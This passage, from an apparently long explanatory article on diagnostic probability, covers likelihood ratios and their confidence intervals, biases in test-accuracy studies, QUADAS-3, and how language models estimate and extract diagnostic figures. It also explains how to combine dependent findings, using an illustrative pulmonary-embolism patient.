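| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |

For pneumonia, the clinicians' median odds were 5 to 12 times too high, and GPT-4's were about 4 to 8 times too high. Fully trained physicians were more accurate than residents on breast cancer (2% against 5%) and on the heart case (5% against 10%), but less accurate on pneumonia, where their median was 85% against the residents' 80%.

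The question described the urinary case as an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without an infection. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's average error was still smaller, at 26 percentage points against 32, because its answers varied less. The middle half of the clinicians' answers ran from 10% to 50%.

An accurate pretest estimate did not guarantee an accurate final one. In the heart case, GPT-4's median estimate was 3% before testing, within the reference range, and 69% after a positive stress test, when the correct answer was between 2% and 11%. These estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 70, whereas the reference ranges imply one of 2 or 3. The fifth case was a plain statistics problem in which the probability of disease after a positive result was 2%. GPT-4 answered correctly, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%.

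*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) repeats the exercise with o1-preview, a later OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. The model's estimates were similar to GPT-4's, except that it came closer to the reference on the stress test. It put pneumonia at 70%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview AI system outperforms human doctors in diagnosing tricky medical cases*. In the same research, the related model o1 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of emergency cases at triage, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two physicians. So these models had become better than doctors at naming diseases, but not much better at estimating probabilities. There seem to be no published results for newer models on the five cases, so evidence about them comes from other tests.

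### Reproducing a score and applying it

Heston and Hwang tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, against the revised Geneva score on every possible combination of the score's items. Seven items are either present or absent and heart rate has three levels, so there are 2⁷ × 3 = 384 combinations.

They first listed the items without naming the score and asked the model to weight each one. It returned the published points exactly in all ten attempts, and again in ten attempts with everyday wording and a different order. They then described each of the 384 patients and asked the model to answer only "low", "intermediate" or "high". One version of the prompt stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and said that anything unlisted was absent. The model classified every patient twice with each version.

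| | Each finding marked present or absent | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients that the model called low | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Correct totals, where the model showed one | 52.8% | 91.8% |

The two versions contain the same information. Heston and Hwang think the long list of absent findings is the most likely cause of the difference, though the prompts also differed in length. When two patients had the same Geneva score, the model more often put the one with more absent findings in the lower category. Heston and Hwang treat the comparison as exploratory because they wrote the second version after seeing the results of the first.

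A model could reasonably disagree with the score or use different cut-offs to sort correct totals, which the weighting prompt didn't ask for, but neither would explain the wrong totals. The model also put about a quarter of the patients in a different category when Heston and Hwang reran the same prompt, and in 2% to 3% of the relevant comparisons, it gave a patient with an additional risk factor a lower category.

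The agreement figures don't predict how often the model would be wrong in a clinic. The score puts 217 of the 384 possible patients in the high group and only 11 in the low group, while real patients usually have few of the findings. The totals also come from the minority of answers in which the model showed its working, and nobody knows which of these patients had a clot. Still, calling a high-risk patient low-risk could be dangerous. A negative D-dimer lowers a 74% probability of a clot to 26%, but software that had started from the low group's 8% would report 1%.

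### Why a next-word probability is not a pretest probability

A language model's next-word probabilities reflect how people tend to finish a sentence, so they can't be read directly as the probability of a diagnosis. If a text begins "The breathless patient turned out to have", the model gives a probability to each possible next word. The probability for a disease is split between its different names, changes with the phrasing, and depends on which patients people choose to write about.

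*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* tested the idea on the 660 hospital patients. The researchers gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, asked whether the patient had a given disease, and took the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". These all fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for both sepsis, which affected 43% of the patients, and heart failure, which affected 11%. A patient with the disease had a higher "yes" probability than a patient without it about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the models to state a percentage did no better.

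An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the same records did much better. A classifier trained on the models' internal representations of the patients also did much better, and for sepsis it nearly matched the ordinary classifier. The models had therefore encoded useful information about the patients that their next-word probabilities did not reflect. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at stating a percentage.

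The two kinds of answer can also disagree within one model. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) supplies figures on how common several conditions are among hospital staff. It reports that the model's next-word probabilities after "Jean is most likely to suffer from" did not match its answer to a direct question about Jean's probability of having a condition.

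Frequencies in text also don't match frequencies in the world. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined which racial and ethnic groups appear near the names of 89 diseases in a large collection of training text. White people appeared most often for 87 of them. In official American statistics, which were available for 15 of the diseases, Indigenous people often had the highest rates. Chen and colleagues then ranked the groups by the probability that various models assigned to sentences linking each group to a disease. On an index where 1 means the same ranking as the official figures and 0 means no relation, no widely used model they tested scored above 0.33, and the average was slightly below zero. These results concern who gets a disease, though, and a model could get that wrong while still estimating fairly well how common the disease is overall.

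### Do models favour rare diseases?

Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, so a model trained on them might overestimate how common rare diseases are. Suppose 100 people have viral pleurisy for every one who has a rare lung disease. If doctors write up one in ten of the rare cases and one in 10,000 of the common ones, the literature will contain ten reports of the rare disease for each report of pleurisy. A model that learned its probabilities from the reports alone would put the odds of the rare disease at 10:1 instead of 1:100, which is a thousand times too high.

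Models are also trained on textbooks and statistics, so whether this happens in practice has to be measured. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 360 published teaching cases and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Given only the patient's history, nine of the ten scored better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. In the routine cases, seven of the ten scored better on common diseases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.62 out of 3 on rare diseases and 0.43 on common ones in the teaching cases, but 0.32 and 0.56 in the routine cases. The models may have seen the teaching cases during training, and only 31 of the routine cases involved a rare disease, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

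Other studies also find that models do worse on rare diseases. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) reports that open models given real hospital records mostly failed to rank the correct rare disease above other conditions. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports strong results for a common lung disease and weaker, more variable results for a rare disease, but it tested only one disease of each kind. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), accuracy was 9 to 25 times higher for less rare diseases than for the rarest. The gap shrank to a factor of 2 to 6 when each disease counted equally, because a few famous diseases made up many of the less rare cases. Famous diseases also appear more often in training text, so the data can't separate the effect of rarity from that of fame.

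These studies do not settle whether models favour rare diseases, because they measure how often a model is right when the patient has one. Detecting overestimation would require counting how often a model names a rare disease for a patient who has a common one. A model could easily miss most rare diseases and still suggest them too often. The evidence does count against the simple claim that training on case reports makes models good at rare diseases in general.

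The setting described in the prompt also affects a model's diagnoses. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz and asked for its three most likely diagnoses, which included the correct one in 64.9% of cases. When they told the model that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases were more likely, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they told it that it was a primary care physician seeing a patient in a clinic, the figure fell to 59.9%, and in some cases the model replaced a correct rare diagnosis with common ones. In a real clinic, this shift toward common diagnoses would often be an improvement. Fukushima and colleagues suggest giving models the disease rates of the region or hospital where they are used, but did not test this.

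## Obtaining a likelihood ratio that can be trusted

The doctor needs a likelihood ratio to update the illustrative patient's 20% pretest probability. The example has so far assumed that the D-dimer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, but a real doctor has to find or calculate such figures and then decide whether they apply to her patient.

### Where to find published ratios

The best-known source of likelihood ratios for symptoms and signs is the Rational Clinical Examination, a series that the journal JAMA has published since 1992. Each article pools the studies on one bedside question. Steven McGee's textbook *Evidence-Based Physical Diagnosis* has tables of likelihood ratios for the physical examination. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of test accuracy, but these usually give pooled sensitivity and specificity, so readers often have to calculate the ratios themselves.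 TheNNT, a free website, publishes short summaries of reviews. New summaries appear irregularly, and its index of *Diagnosis (LR) Reviews* has no entries between February 2022 and November 2024.

Such tables can change which questions a doctor thinks are worth asking. Moosapour and colleagues reproduce one for urinary tract infection. Burning on urination has a ratio of 1.5, and frequent urination 1.8. A woman's belief that she has an infection has a ratio of 4, about the same as a positive dipstick test of her urine (4.2). If she thinks she has no infection, the ratio is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for a negative dipstick.

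### Calculating a ratio and its margin of error

If nobody has published a ratio, the doctor can calculate one from a study's two-by-two table. The result is an estimate, and another sample of patients would give a slightly different one by chance. The usual 95% confidence interval uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has this standard error:

SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a of the n₁ people with the disease had the result, as did b of the n₂ people without the disease. The interval runs from LR × e^(−1.96 × SE) to LR × e^(1.96 × SE).

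In the illustrative table of 1,000 patients, 10 of the 200 people with a clot and 320 of the 800 without one had a negative D-dimer. The negative likelihood ratio is 0.125, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, based on a standard error of 0.31 for the ratio's natural logarithm. A study of 100 patients with the same proportions would give the same ratio with a much wider interval.

| | 1,000 patients | 100 patients |
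|---|---|---|
| LR+ of 1.58, interval | 1.48 to 1.69 | 1.29 to 1.94 |
| LR− of 0.125, interval | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.02 to 0.86 |
| Probability of a clot after a negative result, from 20% | 1.7% to 5.4% | 0.5% to 18% |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the negative likelihood ratio comes from the smallest count, the number of people with a clot whom the test missed. The smaller study had only one such person.

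Small studies are normal in this field. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, analysed 308 studies of tests for clots in the veins and lungs and for related disorders. The median study had 159 patients, and the median share with the disease was 23%, so a typical study would have about 37 people with the disease. A test with 95% sensitivity would miss about two of them. If it missed none, the negative likelihood ratio would be zero, and Bayes' rule would give a probability of zero for the disease after any negative result. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding a half to each cell of the two-by-two table of results.

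### Separate ratios for ranges of a result

The lung scan in Jaeschke and colleagues' paper had a separate likelihood ratio for each of its four grades. For a test that returns a number, such as the D-dimer, researchers can calculate a separate ratio for each range of values. Suppose the 670 positive results in the illustrative table divide as follows (these figures are also invented).

| D-dimer result | With a clot (of 200) | Without (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from 20% |
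|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 10 | 320 | 0.125 | 3% |
| Up to twice the cut-off | 30 | 280 | 0.43 | 10% |
| Two to four times | 50 | 140 | 1.43 | 26% |
| More than four times | 110 | 60 | 7.3 | 65% |

A result just above the cut-off and a result five times higher both count as positive, so the single ratio of 1.58 gives both patients a probability of 28%. With separate ratios, the first patient's probability is 10% and the second's is 65%.

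Ultrasound measurement of pressure in the neck veins, which helps doctors detect fluid overload, shows the same thing with real data. With one cut-off, its sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 79%, giving unimpressive ratios of 3.4 and 0.34. When researchers divided the same measurements into six levels, the ratios ran from zero to infinity. Those extremes call for some caution, because a ratio of zero or infinity means that one of the two groups, patients with the condition or patients without it, had nobody at that level. Adding levels leaves fewer patients in each, so a study needs to be fairly large before the extra levels are useful.

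### Why the rule-in and rule-out mnemonics fail

Many doctors learn a shortcut instead. "SpPin" means that a positive result on a highly specific test rules a disease in, and "SnNout" means that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules it out. Nunes de Alencar (2026) notes that teachers still use these rules as a quick guide to test results.

Kernig's sign is pain or resistance when the doctor tries to straighten the knee of a patient whose hip is bent. In adults with suspected meningitis it has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 5%. SpPin suggests that the sign should rule meningitis in. But the sign is present in 5% of people with meningitis and in 5% of people without it, so

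LR+ = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1

and a positive result leaves the probability exactly where it was. The negative ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, which is also 1. Any two-result test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% is equally useless, because a positive result is just as common in people with the disease as in people without it.

Each mnemonic uses only sensitivity or specificity, but the likelihood ratio depends on both. A hypothetical test that detects only 90% of clots, but is also negative in 90% of people without one, has a negative likelihood ratio of 0.11. It is less sensitive than the illustrative D-dimer test but slightly better at ruling out a clot.

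The shortcut can fail when the disease is rare, even if sensitivity and specificity are both high. For example, an HIV test with 100% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity has a positive likelihood ratio of 500, but if the pretest probability is 1 in 10,000, the probability of infection after a positive result is only about 5%. SpPin is safe only when specificity is 100%, and SnNout only when sensitivity is 100%. SnNout began with a test that reportedly had 100% sensitivity, but doctors later applied both rules to tests whose figures were merely high.

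### How a study's design distorts the ratio

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. A large but poorly designed study can give a narrow interval around the wrong value. The most important design faults concern who took part and how the researchers established who had the disease.

Diseases come in degrees, and people near the borderline are the hardest to classify. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test, which would appear to perform better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the earliest stages of pregnancy. The bowel cancer test CEA failed for a similar reason when doctors used it on early cancers instead of advanced ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to the older term "spectrum bias" because the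 variation is real. A ratio can be correct for the patients in the study and wrong for others. An exercise test for coronary artery disease had a positive ratio of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. For someone with a 20% pretest probability, a positive result would raise the probability of disease to 81% with the first ratio and 49% with the second.

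Case-control studies take this to an extreme. Researchers recruit people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it, so the study contains no doubtful cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection evaluated in 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in that study, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, the probability of infection after a positive result is 78% using the study's figures and 50% using those for the general population.

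Lijmer and colleagues in 1999 and Rutjes and colleagues in 2006 measured how much such faults inflate published accuracy. Both compared studies that had a given fault with studies of the same test that did not, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one (12.7 for the illustrative D-dimer). A relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3 means that the faulty studies report an odds ratio three times as high as the studies without the fault.

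| Design fault | Survey | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of diseased people and controls | Lijmer | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) |
| Severe cases compared with healthy controls | Rutjes | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results | Lijmer | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) |
| Data collected retrospectively | Rutjes | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) |
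| Patients not enrolled consecutively | Rutjes | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |

If a threefold inflation were split equally between the positive and negative likelihood ratios, a negative ratio whose true value was 0.125 would appear as 0.07. The estimate of 4.9 is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect. Nearly all studies have some fault, though. Only 15 of the 218 test evaluations in Lijmer's survey met all eight of its quality criteria, and only one of the 487 studies in Rutjes's had no design deficiency.

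Partial verification, in which only some patients get the reference test, is a less obvious source of error. Suppose the scan is always right, and researchers scan all 670 patients with a positive D-dimer but only 33 of the 330 with a negative one, then analyse only the patients they scanned. They would expect to find one clot among the 33. Sensitivity would then appear to be 190 out of 191, or 99.5%, and specificity 32 out of 512, or 6%. The positive likelihood ratio would fall from 1.58 to 1.06 and the negative ratio from 0.125 to 0.08, making the test look worse at ruling clots in and better at ruling them out.

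The diagnostic odds ratio in this example is still 12.7. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that biases pushing sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions can leave the relative diagnostic odds ratio close to one. Neither survey could therefore be expected to detect partial verification well with that measure.

Differential verification occurs when patients with a negative result get a different reference standard, typically a few months of follow-up instead of a scan. Small clots that dissolve without treatment then count as correct negatives. If follow-up missed half of the ten clots among the illustrative patients with negative results, the negative ratio would appear as 0.06, half its true value. Some doctors would reply that a clot that clears up harmlessly did not need finding. They may be right, but the ratio then no longer measures how well a negative result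 rules out all clots. The same problem affects screening, where few people with a negative result have any further tests. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* reports a simulated screening trial that counted some missed cases as healthy, in which the observed sensitivity of a single test was 14% above its true value.

The reference standard may also be wrong. Researchers often judge the D-dimer against a CT scan of the lung arteries, and the illustrative scan has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%. Among 1,000 patients, it would miss 34 of the 200 clots and report 32 that do not exist. If the two tests err independently, a D-dimer with a true sensitivity of 95% would appear to have 89%, and its negative ratio would appear to be 0.28 instead of 0.125. The patient's probability after a negative result would then appear to be 6% instead of 3%. But the tests may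 well share mistakes. If both tend to miss small clots, researchers would count the patients whose clots both tests miss as correct negatives, and the D-dimer would look better than it is.

Some researchers use a panel of experts as the reference standard. Boschetti and colleagues found that in these studies, the specificity of imaging tests other than ultrasound was 11.8 percentage points lower than in studies with other standards, and the sensitivity of ultrasound was 9.6 points lower.

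### Checking a study with QUADAS

Reviewers look for these faults with a checklist, QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). The latest version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), has six phases. A reviewer assessing the D-dimer, for example, would work through them like this.

1. State the question. How accurate is the D-dimer in adults who come to an emergency department with a suspected clot?
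2. Describe the ideal study for that question. It would enrol every such adult in turn, fix the cut-off in advance, and give everyone the same scan, which a radiologist would read without knowing the blood result.
3. Draw a flow diagram of the patients in the actual study. Partial verification shows up here, as 297 patients with negative results who never had a scan.
4. Choose which of the study's accuracy estimates to assess.
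5. Judge the risk of bias in each estimate under four headings: participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. For the first three, also judge whether the study fits the question.
6. Reach an overall judgement on each estimate.

Reviewers using QUADAS-3 complete the first two phases once per review, the next two once per study, and the last two for every estimate they have chosen, according to the University of Bristol, where some of the developers work. The previous version, QUADAS-2, rated each study as a whole. That was too coarse, because one paper can report a test's accuracy both at a cut-off its researchers fixed beforehand and at whichever cut-off worked best in their own patients. The second figure probably overstates the test's accuracy, even though both come from the same patients and scans.

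The tool relies on its users' judgement, and its guidance, *QUADAS-3 Explanation and Elaboration* (2026), is 25 pages long. Reviewers also have to use it. Boschetti and colleagues examined 85 systematic reviews of tests for clotting disorders and found that a third had made no formal quality assessment. Of the 308 studies that were rated, only 120 (39%) were judged to have a low risk of bias under every heading.

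A doctor also cannot tell from a poor rating how to correct the ratio. Among laboratory tests, Boschetti and colleagues found that studies with doubtful patient selection reported sensitivity 7.6 points lower and specificity 16.3 points higher than the others. If the illustrative D-dimer shifted by that much, its positive ratio would improve from 1.58 to 2.0 but its negative ratio would worsen from 0.125 to 0.22, whereas most earlier work would have predicted inflated accuracy. When Boschetti and colleagues adjusted for differences between the meta-analyses, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Doubtful patient selection also does not always matter much. In *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, leaving out the case-control studies hardly changed the pooled results.

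### Whether a ratio carries over to another setting

A doctor could apply a likelihood ratio from any sound study anywhere if sensitivity and specificity were the same for all patients. Textbooks often teach that these measures are properties of the test, and that only the probability of disease depends on the patient. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable" for practical purposes and sets aside the exceptions as an advanced topic.

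The assumption that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same whatever the disease's prevalence is only roughly right. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses and found that sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. In a later and much larger sample of 6,909 studies from Cochrane reviews, the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the lowest quarter. The odds of a negative result in someone without the disease were 0.47 times as high.

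Changes of this size matter most for very specific tests. If the illustrative CT scan's figures came from low-prevalence studies and the doctor worked in a high-prevalence hospital, applying these averages would raise its sensitivity from 83% to 88% and lower its specificity from 96% to 92%. Its positive likelihood ratio would fall from 20.8 to 10.8. A positive scan would then raise a patient's probability of disease from 20% to 73%, instead of to 84%.

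Prevalence probably does not cause much of this directly. Where a disease is common, the patients who have it are often sicker, and those who don't often have something similar. Referral has the same effect, because family doctors send on the patients who look as if they have the disease. Specialists therefore see more advanced cases and more conditions that closely resemble the disease, so sensitivity should be higher after referral and specificity lower.

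Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues checked this for 13 tests in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (2025) and found no general pattern. All seven symptoms and signs were 3 to 30 percentage points more sensitive before referral, the opposite of the prediction, although the confidence intervals overlapped for all but one. A rapid influenza test was also 21 points more sensitive before referral, while ultrasound for sinusitis was 22 points less sensitive. Rapid tests for streptococcal throat infection performed about the same in both settings. The average tendency in the Cochrane data therefore can't serve as a correction factor for any particular test.

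Leeflang and colleagues suggest that doctors use prevalence to pick the studies that best match their own patients, since the underlying causes are hard to identify. Sometimes the reason for a mismatch is obvious. For example, surgery raises D-dimer levels in people who have no clot, so the test's specificity falls after an operation. If it fell to 10% while sensitivity stayed at 95%, the negative likelihood ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.125. Jaeschke and colleagues' 78-year-old surgical patient, who had a 70% probability of a clot before the test, would then have a 54% probability after a negative result, instead of 23%.

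### How reliably software extracts the numbers

Software could take a likelihood ratio from a language model's memory or calculate one from the counts in a published study. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the ratios that models recall with published ones. The closest evidence is old, but in that comparison, by Rodman and colleagues, GPT-4's stress-test estimates implied a ratio that was far too high.

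Extraction is better documented. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction* (2026), Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues tested four systems on 16 datasets from eight papers about two urine tests for bladder cancer. Each system had to report the four cells of the two-by-two table. Five datasets did not contain enough information to do this, so the correct answer for those was "not derivable". Three systems were general language models. The fourth, *MedNuggetizer* (2025), runs a language model over the same documents several times and groups the answers. Each system processed all 16 datasets 20 times.

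| System | Correct answers (of 320) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 313 | 97.8% |
| MedNuggetizer | 312 | 97.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 308 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 301 | 94.1% |

Four clinicians each extracted the same datasets once and got 40 of 64 extractions right. They took a median of 42 minutes, compared with 7 to 14 minutes for the systems. On the five datasets with missing information, the systems invented a table only once in 400 attempts.

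Every wrong answer that changed a measure of accuracy came from a single paper, and Gemini 3 Pro got the table for one of that paper's tests right in only 7 of 20 runs. On the other papers the failures left the measures unchanged, which suggests that the systems had mostly declined to answer. The errors in the measures could be large, with sensitivity off by as much as 14.3 percentage points. If the illustrative D-dimer's sensitivity were underestimated by that much, at 81%, the figure would not look odd to a doctor, but the negative ratio would be 0.48 and the patient's probability after a negative result would be 11% instead of 3%.

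The near-absence of invented tables also depended on the prompt. The main prompt told the systems to use only counts that the paper stated outright. Kravchuk and colleagues also gave the three general models a looser prompt that let them reconstruct missing counts from percentages under fixed rules. All three then got every complete dataset right in three runs. But on the four datasets with ambiguous information, they attempted a reconstruction 22 of 36 times, and five of those attempts were internally inconsistent. A program could catch such errors by checking that the cells add up to the reported totals.

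Copying four counts from a paper is about the easiest form of the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models, including versions of the same three, on extracting 22 items from each of 91 papers. The models matched the experts' answers exactly 46.5% to 56.4% of the time. They scored around 90% on simple categories and 2.7% to 15.5% on items that required clinical judgement or information from several parts of a paper. The scoring was strict, and on one item all four models scored zero because of how they presented the answer.

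Human reviewers do not set a high standard for accuracy either. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a check of 201 systematic reviews of side effects, in which two thirds of the meta-analyses contained at least one extraction error.

The harder items are the ones a reviewer needs for QUADAS, such as how the researchers recruited patients and who had the reference standard. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested three older models on reports of randomised trials, including judgements about risk of bias. The models usually extracted information correctly but often left out key information, and prompts tailored to the task improved this by up to 15%. Such an omission is serious in an accuracy study, where a single sentence may be the only sign that most patients with a negative result never had a scan.

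## Combining findings without counting the same evidence twice

The illustrative patient's doctor has several findings to weigh, including breathlessness, crackles and a positive D-dimer, and may soon have a CT scan as well. If she has a likelihood ratio for each, she could multiply the ratios together. This reliably gives the right answer only when the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that among people with the same disease status, knowing one finding does not help predict another.

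### Why independent ratios multiply

For two findings, A and B, Bayes' rule needs the likelihood ratio of the pair. The chance of having both is the chance of having A, times the chance of having B among people who already have A. The ratio for the pair is therefore

LR(A and B) = [P(A | disease) / P(A | no disease)] × [P(B | disease, A) / P(B | no disease, A)]

where P(A | disease) means the probability of A among people with the disease. The first bracket is the ordinary ratio for A. The second is the ratio for B among people who already have A, which studies of B alone do not report. If the findings are conditionally independent, B is equally common with or without A in each group, so the second bracket equals the ordinary ratio for B.

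Multiplication would also work if A made B more common by the same factor in both groups, but a doctor has no reason to expect this. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* describes the simple product as wrong for dependent tests and instead estimates each test's accuracy given the earlier tests' results.

Findings can be associated in the whole population and still be conditionally independent given disease status. If the D-dimer and the CT scan err independently, 20% of all the illustrative patients have a positive scan, compared with 26% of those with a positive D-dimer, because more of the patients with a positive D-dimer have a clot. This association does not cause evidence to be counted twice when the two results are combined.

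### How large the error can be

Suppose two findings each occur in 80% of people with a clot and 20% of people without one, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. Among 1,000 people like the illustrative patient, 160 of the 200 with a clot and 160 of the 800 without one have the first finding, so having it raises the probability of a clot from 20% to 50%. The effect of the second finding depends on how much it overlaps with the first.

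| Second finding | Clot, both findings | No clot, both findings | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Partly overlaps with it | 144 | 80 | 64% |
| Merely repeats it | 160 | 160 | 50% |

A doctor who multiplies the ratios gets 80% in all three cases. The error grows with the number of findings. Ten findings with a ratio of 1.5 each, all reflecting the same thing, should raise the probability from 20% to 27%, but multiplying them gives 94%. Double-counting can also make a disease seem less likely than it is. Two findings with a ratio of 0.25 each lower the probability from 20% to 1.5% if they are independent, but only to 6% if one repeats the other.

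Repeating a test raises the same problem. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that enough repetitions of even a lopsided test will give an accurate diagnosis if the results are conditionally independent. On that assumption, five positive D-dimers would raise the illustrative patient's probability of a clot to 71%. But if a laboratory ran the test five times on one blood sample, any cause other than a clot that raised the first result would also raise the others.

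Researchers can check for dependence between tests by comparing how many patients a model predicts will have a given set of results with how many do. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* fitted a model that assumed conditional independence to the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The model predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five, but 69 were.

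### The D-dimer and the CT scan together

The example patient's positive D-dimer raised the probability of a clot from 20% to 28% (odds of 0.396). *Multidetector Computed Tomography for Acute Pulmonary Embolism* reports a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96% for CT scans with a conclusive result. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.83 / 0.04 = 20.75 for a positive scan and 0.17 / 0.96 = 0.177 for a negative one.

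If the scan is positive: 0.396 × 20.75 = 8.21, a probability of 89%

If the scan is negative: 0.396 × 0.177 = 0.070, a probability of 6.6%

These figures assume that the two tests err independently, but both could miss the same small clot, because it releases fewer fragments into the blood and is harder to see on a scan. *Accuracy of single-detector spiral CT in the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (van Strijen, de Monyé and colleagues, 2005) found that CT detected 86% of clots in the segmental or larger arteries of the lung, but only 21% of those in the smaller, subsegmental branches. *Rapid ELISA Assay for Plasma D-Dimer* found that the D-dimer test had sensitivities of 98% and 76% for the same two groups of clots in 342 patients. The scanners in the first study are now outdated, and the patients in the second had already received heparin, which may have lowered their D-dimer, so the exact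 figures matter less than the finding that both tests missed more of the small clots.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 clots are small. The D-dimer misses 8 small clots and 2 larger ones, and the scan misses 24 small and 10 larger, so their overall sensitivities are still 95% and 83%. Among clots of the same size, the two tests err independently.

| D-dimer and scan | Probability of a clot if the tests err independently | Probability if small clots defeat both |
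|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 89% | 89% |
| Positive, then negative | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Both negative | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The example patient's figures hardly change. A positive D-dimer makes it less likely that any clot is small, so a negative scan is slightly more reassuring than in the simple calculation. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general pattern, in which the second of two tests that tend to agree is more sensitive after a positive first result and less sensitive after a negative one.

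Multiplying the likelihood ratios is dangerous when both tests are negative, particularly if the doctor had strong reasons to suspect a clot. For a patient with a 70% pretest probability, it gives a 5% probability of a clot afterward, but the true figure in this example would be 13%.

It is uncertain how strongly clot size links the two tests in practice. *D-Dimer/Fibrinogen Ratio and Radiological Severity Scores in Acute Pulmonary Embolism* found only weak correlations between D-dimer measurements and the amount of clot visible on CT. But everyone in the study had a diagnosed embolism, so it could not show what happens with clots that both tests miss.

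### What happens to ranking and to calibration

A program that treats findings as independent can rank patients by risk well but estimate the risk itself poorly. Monti and Cooper (1998), in *The impact of modeling the dependencies among patient findings on classification accuracy*, showed this with records of 2,287 pneumonia patients. They used up to 158 findings to predict which patients would have a severe complication, die within 30 days or need intensive care for certain emergencies. They built each model on 1,601 patients and tested it on the other 686.

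One model treated the findings as independent. The second sorted patients into hidden groups, inferred from the data, and assumed independence only among patients with the same outcome in the same group. Monti and Cooper measured how well the models ranked patients by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a patient who has the outcome than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored almost the same, at 0.851 and 0.849.

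The two models differed in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. Monti and Cooper divided the probabilities into bands 10 percentage points wide. The independence model was consistent with perfect calibration in only one of its six bands. The second model was consistent in four of nine, which is better but still not good, and Monti and Cooper did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. A third model, which relied on hidden groups alone, was consistent in three of four bands, but it never gave anyone a probability above 40% and ranked patients worse, with an area of 0.813.

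Double-counting often pushes every patient's probability towards 0% or 100% without changing their order, so the ranking can still be right. The ranking fails when some patients' evidence overlaps more than others'. Suppose one patient has three findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, all reflecting the same thing, and another has a single finding with a ratio of 4. Starting from 20%, the first patient's probability should be 33% and the second's 50%. Multiplying all three ratios gives the first patient 67%, which wrongly ranks them above the second.

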